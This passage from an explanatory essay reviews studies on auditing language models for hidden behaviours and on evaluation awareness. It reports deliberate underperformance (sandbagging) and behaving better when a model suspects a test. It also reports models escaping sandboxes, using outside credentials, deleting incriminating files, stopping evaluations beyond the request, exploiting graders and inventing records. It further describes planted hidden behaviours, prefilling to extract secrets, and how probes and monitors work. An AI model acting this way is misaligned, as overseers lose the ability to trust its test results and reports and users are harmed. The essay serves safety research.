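Sheshadri and colleagues solved this problem by replacing the people with an AI agent, which they could restart as often as they liked. They also used 56 models instead of one, all made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

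The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, training some models on chat transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, also in two ways. The milder method trained a model to imitate answers from which the researchers had removed the confession. The tougher method also penalised confessions. Combining each behaviour with both ways of planting it and both ways of suppressing confessions produced 56 models.

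The investigator was always Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under test, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran each configuration 896 times, 16 for each model tested.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three of the extra tools were unusual ways of prompting. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue, user persona sampling means having the model write the user's next message, and text completion means having it continue raw text with no chat format. These tools gave the agent no advantage, with success rates between 34.5% and 35.0%. But when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for each tool and returned all the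 results together, success rose to 51.6% with prefilling, 53.2% with user persona sampling and 58.0% with text completion, higher than with any other tools.

The five white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens translates activations from the middle of a network into the words they would produce if the computation stopped there.

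The value of the white-box tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. The tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had the same milder training but had learned from transcripts. On models with the tougher training, they lowered success by 3.5 points for models that had learned from documents and 3.8 points for those that had learned from transcripts. Even where the white-box tools helped most, text completion with the helper model did far better, at 86.6%.

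The black-box tools also did poorly on the hardest targets. On models that had learned from transcripts and had the tougher training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse. AuditBench gives good evidence that clever prompting beats current white-box tools on models that are fairly easy to expose, but little evidence about which would work better on a model that conceals its behaviour well.

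### Evidence that the agent couldn't use

Steering the models towards honesty did worst of all, with a success rate of 22.3%, about 13 points below plain chat. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its effort investigating why their answers differed from the unsteered ones. Under Good's theorem, free evidence never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off in expectation, but this agent wasn't ideal, and its evidence wasn't free because following a false lead used up part of its 25,000 tokens.

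A tool may turn up accurate evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent barely used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without the helper, the agent never tried text completion. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

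In other runs, the agent had the right clue but couldn't interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to the cheating. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't work out what the model was doing. It made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. When summaries from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, described one model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

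The gap makes it harder to say what AuditBench measured. The prompting tools were useless until the researchers added a helper model, so the large difference between white-box and black-box tools may partly reflect how well each suited this agent. The researchers also put work into the white-box tools, including several stages of filtering to remove noise. A better agent might still get more out of them, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a tool's packaging may matter less as agents improve. For now, though, a developer that wants an automated audit has to use existing agents.

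Another limit is that AuditBench did not penalize false accusations. Every model had a hidden behavior, and only one of the agent's ten guesses had to be right. False accusations would matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to withhold a model.

### When prompting could have done the same job

A white-box tool can appear to add internal evidence when it only helped draw out something that prompting alone could have recovered. In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. For example, if an investigator finds a hidden behaviour by talking to a model and using a sparse autoencoder, the autoencoder may have been necessary, or the model might have revealed the behaviour to anyone who asked in the right way.

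To separate the two, Zhong and colleagues controlled what each model would reveal about itself. They trained 720 small models (two billion parameters each) to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled facts. In one scenario, a model decides whether to violate a safety policy, given facts such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on. Each model followed its own planted rule, which used between one and four of the ten facts. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a confident false explanation that cited only facts the real rule ignored, and the rest learned no explanation.

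An AI investigator saw ten random decisions by a model, worked out a rule, and used the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. In each configuration, the investigator received at most one other kind of information. The table shows its accuracy in per cent, with 90% confidence intervals of about two points either way.

| Extra information | Model trained without explanations | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
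|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When explanations were absent or false, gradient-based methods added roughly 3 to 5 points compared with using the ten decisions alone. A gradient measures how much a slight change in each part of the input would shift the model's answer, and relevance patching refines this idea. The sparse autoencoder, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit in any of the three conditions.

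Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much internal evidence can add. Let *Y* be the model's decision on a new input *X*. Let *D* be the decisions that the investigator has already seen, *V* the model's explanation, and *W* the output of a white-box tool. Write *A*(*D*, *V*) for the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve from *D*, *V* and the new input, and *A*(*D*, *V*, *W*) for the best accuracy if it also has *W*. Then

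0 ≤ *A*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − *A*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The term *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already knows everything that black-box access revealed. The gain in accuracy can't exceed the square root of half this information.

If someone always bets on the likelier answer, new evidence can raise their accuracy by at most the average amount it moves the probability of a yes. Pinsker's inequality, a standard theorem, limits that average to the square root of half the information.

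If the tool's output only repeats what the transcript already revealed, it adds no information and the gain is zero. A gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of extra information (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), which is very little compared with the maximum of about 0.69 nats in a yes-or-no answer. But the formula gives only the maximum gain for an ideal predictor, and a tool could provide plenty of information in a form that no current agent can use.

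Most of the tools in Pando gave the wrong kind of information. For one scenario, Zhong and colleagues analyzed why each method's importance scores varied across the input facts. With the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which fact was being scored, and whether the model's rule used that fact explained only another 2%. With relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly picked up what the model was reading about, while relevance patching picked up what affected the decision.

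Even the gradient methods' advantage needs some caution. One comparison method, an ordinary program with no access to the model's internals, searched for decision rules consistent with the ten examples. It reached 78.5% on models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. But the program was given the kind of rule to look for, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The investigator also couldn't choose its ten inputs. If it could, it might change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changed, which would reveal much of what a gradient does.

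### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested models that use knowledge they deny having. One model gives hints about a secret word, another follows encoded instructions, and a third tailors its advice to the user's gender while claiming not to know it. A small language model then tries to guess the secret, with or without the output of a tool.

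Prefilling worked best. The researchers asked about the secret and started the model's answer with words like "My secret is:", and the model often completed the sentence. Prefilling and user persona sampling both succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped the guesser, but less. Almost nothing worked on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Prefilling did notably better when the researchers asked for it in another language.

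White-box tools failed here because a model asked for its secret can refuse without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it. This problem may apply more widely. Hubinger made a similar point about auditing for deception, since a model may be ready to deceive before it has thought about doing so. When Cywiński and colleagues used ordinary requests that required the secret, such as asking for a hint, white-box tools considerably improved the guesser's success.

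Prefilling counts as black-box because it uses only text, but many outside auditors can't do it. Ordinary chat services don't let them write the start of the model's answer or have the model generate the user's next message. Developers could allow both without sharing the weights, and results from AuditBench and Cywiński and colleagues suggest this would help auditors a great deal.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

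*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) studies odd behaviours that arose on their own. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B was given a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The input names caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

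Experiments like this show whether a claim about cause and effect is true. Karvonen and colleagues collected 1,294 such claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular change to a prompt would greatly change how often a behaviour occurred. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 how likely each claim was to be true. In the baseline, Opus saw only the conversation. In the other conditions, it could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

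The researchers scored the predictions by the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Opus scored 0.814 with the conversation alone, 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder, 0.810 with the activation oracle and 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder. GPT-5.5 also gained nothing from the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse with some of them, falling from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

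Opus did use the tools' output, which changed its answer for roughly one claim in ten. Sometimes this helped, as when descriptions of the activations correctly suggested that Gemma had memorised a mistaken explanation of a piece of code. In another case, the descriptions misled Opus. A model had answered a request about the streaming site Twitch by picking a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions kept referring to famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, although it had got this right without them.

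The outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of the causal link for only 0.6% of the true causal claims. This may explain why the same kinds of tools look better on planted behaviours. If a model is hiding the word "gold", that concept stands out when it is active in a conversation that never mentions gold. In the Twitch example, though, the cause was already in the prompt along with hundreds of other words.

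The comparison left out some of the strongest white-box methods. Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow steering or activation patching, because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict. They also didn't test circuit analysis or gradients, which did best in Pando. And anyone with access to Gemma could have answered the test questions without white-box tools, by changing the prompts and looking at the results. White-box tools would matter most for questions that no such experiment can answer, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested affected its behavior. Developers do use interpretability for such questions on production models, but its failure on cases that can be checked is a reason to treat those findings cautiously.

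Nanda and others have suggested that interpretability is better at proposing explanations than at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five guesses. In every case, both models gave the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, and the researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions. But anyone who claims that a tool led them to a new idea should check whether a good language model would have suggested it without the tool.

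### Models that underperform on purpose

Black-box testing has the most trouble with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of a sandbagging game that AISI organised with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research non-profit. A red team trained five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

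The investigators had 160 person-hours to examine the five models with prompts, transcripts and probes for deception. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to copy a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked genuine.

The probes did better than the black-box methods and detected signs of deception in one of the sandbaggers on many tests. This is an advantage for a white-box method where black-box testing is weakest, but it didn't lead to the right verdicts. The double negatives also triggered the probes, and the investigators couldn't easily tell how far to trust the probes' results. The team relied too much on transcripts, which made innocent models look suspicious.

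The investigators then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models. After training on a single correct answer, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. Some innocent models improved as well, so the investigators still got only two of the five right. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now as a way to remove sandbagging, even if a developer can't tell which models are doing it.

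Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to be able to do this kind of fine-tuning, so its success supports the case for greater access rather than the case for interpretability. Fine-tuning might work less well on a model whose underperformance arose on its own than on one with a planted password. Taylor and colleagues give no general error rates, because they had only ten models, including those from a practice round, and a single team of investigators.

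### How far the results apply to real models

Hostility to interpretability probably doesn't explain the disappointing results, because most of this evidence didn't come from the field's critics. Samuel Marks, who led the first large auditing game, is also an author of AuditBench, the sandbagging study, the secret knowledge paper, and the counterfactual experiments. Nanda is an author of the secret knowledge paper too, and his team at Google DeepMind had already cut back its work on sparse autoencoders by then.

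A more serious problem is that nearly all the hidden behaviours came from narrow training, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one behaviour. This can leave obvious traces. Szablewski and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers compared a model's activations before and after such training. Steering the model along the average difference often exposed the behaviour, even with unrelated prompts. The traces were weaker when the training also included unrelated material.

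Cywiński and colleagues found this problem in their own work. In an early draft, white-box tools did unrealistically well at finding the secret word. The researchers then added unrelated chat to the training data, ten times as much as the material about the secret, and most of the advantage disappeared.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how the training method affects the performance of white-box tools. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and tried to make models with the same quirk show it about equally often. White-box tools still did far better on some models than on others. The tools often did worst when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the developer's original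 training process, which is closer to how real faults arise. Quirks learned by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder to find.

If narrow training makes planted behaviours too easy to find with white-box tools, then those tools' losses in AuditBench look even worse for interpretability. But narrow training can also help black-box tools. Text completion worked best on models trained on documents, probably because asking for raw text led them to reproduce something like their training material. A fault that emerged gradually over months of training might be harder to find, and nobody knows which kind of tool would become less effective.

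The models were also small or dated. Pando used models with two billion parameters, and AuditBench used one that Meta released in 2024. Leading models in 2026 can do much more reasoning without writing it down and have more control over what they write, which might make prompting less effective relative to white-box tools. But larger models might also be harder to interpret, so size alone doesn't favour either kind of method.

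Tools are also improving. Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders are recent inventions, and their designers may find better ways to train them. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours and $600 trying to improve on relevance patching. It tried 78 variants and gained only one or two points of accuracy. This is limited evidence that simple tuning won't be enough, though people or a stronger agent might think of a new approach.

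Positive results need checking too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent signs of social emotion. Many interpretability methods can fail in a similar way by producing plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A probe on a random language model can even predict to some extent whether a film review is positive, although the model has learned nothing. Researchers can guard against this by running the same analysis on a network that lacks what they are looking for, as Cywiński and colleagues did. White-box evidence from the original models, which had no secret, didn't help the guesser, except with the hidden instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

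### Why a weaker tool can still be worth having

Text completion with a helper model is the best choice for someone who can use only one AuditBench tool. A developer can use several, but as with audits and red-teaming, a second tool helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose, for illustration, that one detector misses 30% of dangerous models and a weaker one misses 60%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%, so the weaker detector catches two fifths of the dangerous models that the first one misses. If it catches only models that the first detector also catches, the developer still misses 30%.

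Using two detectors also increases false alarms. If one wrongly flags 5% of safe models and the other 10%, and their false alarms are independent, a developer that responds to either will investigate 14.5% of its safe models. Another source of false alarms would have been a serious drawback in the sandbagging game, where the investigators accused every innocent model.

AuditBench has an example of a tool that is weaker on average but makes different mistakes, although the tool is a black-box one. An agent with summaries from Petri succeeded in 30.9% of runs, compared with 35.5% for plain chat. But the agent with Petri found one hidden behaviour, agreeing with users even when they were wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat. Plain chat found another, an excessive concern for animal welfare, in 60 runs, compared with 37 for the agent with Petri.

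For a developer who can do only two runs and doesn't know which of these behaviours it is looking for, it would be well worth replacing one run of plain chat, the better tool, with a run of the weaker one. If the runs are independent, two runs with plain chat would both miss the agreeable model about 54% of the time and the animal-welfare model about 0.4% of the time. With one run of each tool, the figures are 26% and 2.6%.

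White-box tools complement prompting in this way in some studies but not in others. In the counterfactual experiments, they mostly didn't. Predictions based only on the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions scored 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5. But adding the descriptions to the prediction from the conversation improved its score by only 0.001, because the conversation already contained nearly all the useful information in them.

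Pando is more encouraging for white-box methods. An investigator that relied on a false explanation was more likely to attribute the model's decisions to the wrong facts, and was less accurate than it could have been by ignoring the explanation. Relevance patching showed no significant sign of being misled like this. Its advantage was small, but it came from the models that gave false explanations, which are the ones a developer would most want another way to check.

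## Has interpretability changed real safety decisions?

White-box tools can help a company evaluate its own models even when clever prompting outperforms them in experiments. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025, and believed this was the first time anyone had done so with a leading language model. An audit like this could change whether a developer releases a model, which safeguards it adds, how it trains the next one, or how far it trusts its own tests.

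### The Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic's researchers noticed a problem before they examined Sonnet 4.5's internals. As training went on, the model remarked more and more often that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but it said it suspected a test more than 80% of the time.

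The 0% in Google DeepMind's account of the case comes from these scenarios and a few similar sets, and doesn't cover all of Anthropic's alignment tests. In Anthropic's broader automated audits, the score for misaligned behaviour improved by more than 50% compared with Claude Sonnet 4. The 100 scenarios also closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, which is another reason to discount a perfect result.

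The simplest correction, ignoring every run in which the model mentions a test, works only if the model always says so when it suspects one. To find out whether unspoken suspicion mattered too, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. Features for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text were among the ten that had grown most on the 100 scenarios. The researchers measured them on the prompts alone, so the model's remarks about testing couldn't explain the growth.

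They then subtracted 14 directions from the model's activations. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, and the other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. The researchers adjusted the strength by hand until the behaviour changed noticeably but the text still made sense.

On the 100 scenarios, subtracting any of the 14 directions made Sonnet 4.5 mention testing significantly less often. Some directions had no effect on its actions, most of the others produced misbehaviour in 1–5% of scenarios, and the maximum was 8–9%. The DeepMind team's "roughly 8%" is accurate but is the top of the range. Two other sets gave different results.

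| Test | Runs in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing | Misbehaviour before steering | Misbehaviour after steering | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random features of the same size. The model mentioned testing somewhat less often but never misbehaved, so disturbing the network doesn't by itself explain the effect.

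The exact figure is less certain than the effect. If a model misbehaves in 8 of 100 independent scenarios, its true rate could plausibly be from about 3.5% to 15%. This set alone doesn't establish whether the steered Sonnet 4.5 was safer than Sonnet 4. The research sabotage results show a much clearer improvement.

Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some directions mixed suspicion of a test with ethical behaviour, in which case subtracting them would remove both. It thought this unlikely because the contrasting prompts never mentioned good or bad conduct. Steering might also have made the model reason worse. In one run, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual for unsteered models that misbehave.

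The researchers also ran a check without steering. They took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and tested whether four of the features predicted which ones were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features did only slightly better than chance. The model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested probably explained a small part of its good behaviour in these scenarios.

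Steering mostly made the model more likely to follow harmful instructions or go along with leading scenarios. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to deceive them. They suspected instead that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles.

### What Anthropic did with the result

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, which it chose mainly by testing for dangerous capabilities such as helping to make weapons. When it explained the release decision, it didn't mention the steering experiment or any rate of steered misbehaviour that would have stopped the release. The experiment did affect its assessment of the model's alignment. Anthropic concluded that part of the apparent improvement came from the model's awareness of being tested, and that even in the worst case Sonnet 4.5 seemed no more misaligned than its predecessors.

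Good's argument implies that evidence is worth gathering only if some possible result would change the decision. A steered rate of 60% might well have delayed Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic's published reasoning doesn't establish this.

Black-box methods had already found much of the problem. The model's remarks had shown that it recognised tests, and Anthropic had tried to make its automated audits more realistic by having a separate model reject any of the auditor's messages that looked artificial. This reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that test awareness wasn't the main cause of the improvement, because Sonnet 4.5 also did better in situations that could easily arise in ordinary use, where it couldn't know it was being tested.

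The white-box work added evidence that unspoken awareness affected the model's actions, and gave a rough estimate of how much. Anthropic's main practical conclusion was that it urgently needed more realistic tests. It also recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety testing before release.

The same worry soon affected what Anthropic published. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results for a set of scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected it to be suspicious even when it didn't say so. Those remarks were enough to discredit the test, though the Sonnet 4.5 experiment gave Anthropic a reason to take unspoken suspicion seriously too.

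### Looking for unspoken suspicion in later models

Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on later models, with less dramatic results. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the company's finding that suppressing test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers. Results on other tests changed little.

Opus 4.6 might therefore be easier to misuse in deployment than its test results suggested. But suspicion of a test may also be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, a real attempt at misuse would make it suspicious too, and the steered result would exaggerate the risk. Steering also made the model mention testing less but had little effect on its unspoken awareness, so the steered result can't show how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

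Anthropic also tried natural-language autoencoders, which turn activations into ordinary sentences, on the same model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that these descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked their findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt. This was sensible because, in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, the same kind of tool added nothing to what could be learned by reading the conversation.

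By spring 2026, Anthropic was routinely measuring models' unspoken awareness of being tested. According to hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, in *Evaluation Awareness*, this awareness appeared in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

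In November, Anthropic faced much the same puzzle with Claude Mythos 5.2 as it had with Sonnet 4.5. It tested the model on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But it also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected a test.

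This time an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audits. A judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10, giving 6 or more if the internal readings linked test awareness to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that these scores don't measure whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers of the system card therefore can't tell how much of the improvement to expect outside tests.

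An outside tester got part of an answer with very little effort. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in one environment where Claude models tend to cheat. Adding a line that called the environment part of a benchmark measuring behaviour cut the cheating rate of Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, from 34% to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, and the method can't show how suspicious Fable already was without the extra line. The gap between a truly unsuspecting model and a suspicious one may therefore be larger than 27 points. Anthropic could combine the two approaches by using white-box readings to sort transcripts by suspicion and then comparing behaviour.

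### Explaining misbehaviour that people had already seen

Other uses of interpretability started from a visible fault. A behavioural test found that Opus 4.5 sometimes left out damaging information about Anthropic. As dave-engineer (2025) describes the test, researchers let the model use a search tool whose results the user couldn't see, then planted a false report that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. To investigate the omissions, Anthropic used interpretability to examine which features were active, and also sampled text in which the model wasn't playing its usual assistant role.

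The cases involving Mythos Preview were more serious. In one, it posted confidential code publicly against the user's wishes. In another, a user asked it to stop one evaluation and it stopped everyone's evaluations. In *Section 4a*, hugobowne reports that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during such episodes. Anthropic found something similar in Mythos 5 in June. Its analyses indicated that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out.

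This distinction could affect how developers fix the fault. If a model stops every evaluation because it misunderstood the request, clearer instructions should help, but if it knew it was crossing a line, it may need different training. However, a feature for concealment could also be active because the model is considering concealment and rejecting it, or because the situation merely resembles stories about deceit. Anthropic was fairly confident that Mythos Preview was trying to finish its users' tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal.

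Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos* claims that Mythos Preview worked out how to exploit the systems grading it while writing something different in its chain of thought, and that only white-box tools could detect this. Vellum, which sells software for building AI products, is a secondary source. If its account is right, this would be much stronger evidence for interpretability, and the kind of case Amodei and others had in mind when they argued that behavioural evidence isn't enough. Even then, black-box testers might have found the tendency by changing what the grader rewarded and checking whether the model's answers changed to match.

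Anthropic also used white-box tools to search more transcripts than people could read. In *Section 4b*, hugobowne describes a system that sampled transcripts from Mythos Preview's training and flagged some of them using sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and distress. The flags determined which transcripts received attention, and that is useful even when a person or a language model makes the final judgement.

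### What drove the release decisions of 2026

Mythos Preview is the clearest case in which Anthropic held a model back. thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos* that the company didn't release it to the public at first because it could have given attackers previously unknown ways to break into a huge range of software. Anthropic could learn this without interpretability, by giving the model hacking tasks.

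In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, attributes this to recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the change was based on how models had behaved. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the estimate at "low".

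Interpretability could still influence such estimates indirectly. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, one of which is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. The company supports this claim partly with its alignment assessments, several of which have included white-box work. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

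The decision on Mythos 5.2 followed a similar pattern. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic checked whether the new model weakened any of its existing claims. The model's greater capabilities weakened several, but the company thought its conclusions still held. thezvi tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but worried that a company could keep explaining away small changes long after the original argument stopped being believable. A white-box finding could guard against this if Anthropic decided in advance what result would overturn a claim.

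### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's record relies much more on behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language news report from December, summarises OpenAI's account of how it measures alignment. The company uses three behavioural methods: fixed tests, observation of models during training and use, and auditing agents that use a lot of computing power to search for failures. The agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records.

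OpenAI also measured, without steering, how testing affects models' behaviour. In a study published on 3 November, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared models' results on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, which called for the opposite behaviour. The researchers caution that the test situations only approximately matched the real ones.

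Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion about Gemini in 2026. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on evaluation awareness, Gemini didn't reliably behave better when it recognised an artificial scenario. It behaved less ethically when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking challenge. In one run, it reasoned that blackmail was obviously the solution.

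These results make it harder to generalize from Sonnet 4.5. Subtracting test awareness might reveal hidden misbehaviour or remove misbehaviour, depending on how a model represents the test's purpose. Predicting behaviour in deployment may require knowing in some detail how the model represents its situation, and a single direction in its activations is unlikely to contain all of that.

Outsiders know less about white-box work at OpenAI and Google than at Anthropic, partly because those two companies publish less. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi calls OpenAI's system card for that model stingy compared with Anthropic's. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complains that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro mentioned many tests without giving their results. Anthropic probably uses interpretability more in its release process, but comparing system cards exaggerates the gap if the other two companies use it without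 reporting it.

### Probes as everyday monitors

Most AI safety decisions in a large company are much smaller than whether to release a model. Many thousands of times a day, the company has to decide whether a conversation needs a closer look. Probes suit this job because they read activations the model has already computed, so they need little extra computation.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in AuditBench, each layer's activation for a word or word fragment is a list of 8,192 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, which takes 8,192 multiplications. The model performs roughly 70 billion multiplications to process the same fragment, so the probe increases the total by about one part in 8.5 million. A separate monitoring model with 8 billion parameters would need about a million times as many multiplications as the probe, because it has to process the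 whole text from scratch.

Besides paying to run a probe, a developer needs labelled examples of what it should detect and usually has to train a new probe for every new model, because the same activations no longer mean the same thing. A developer can often reuse a monitor that reads text on the next model without changing it.

In OpenAI's monitoring system, probes first filter exchanges, and a language model then reviews the ones they flag. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of a million daily exchanges are harmful, and that a probe flags 90 of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. The language model then reads about 10,000 exchanges a day instead of a million, which cuts the cost of its review by 99%. If it recognises 95% of the harmful exchanges it reads, the system catches about 86 of the 100, compared with 95 if the model reviewed everything.

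With the probe, the developer therefore misses nine or ten harmful exchanges a day that full review would catch. But if it could review only 1% of its traffic and chose that 1% at random, it would catch about one a day. Full review makes more sense where a missed case could do more damage, as in the coding sessions and training runs for which OpenAI skips the probes.

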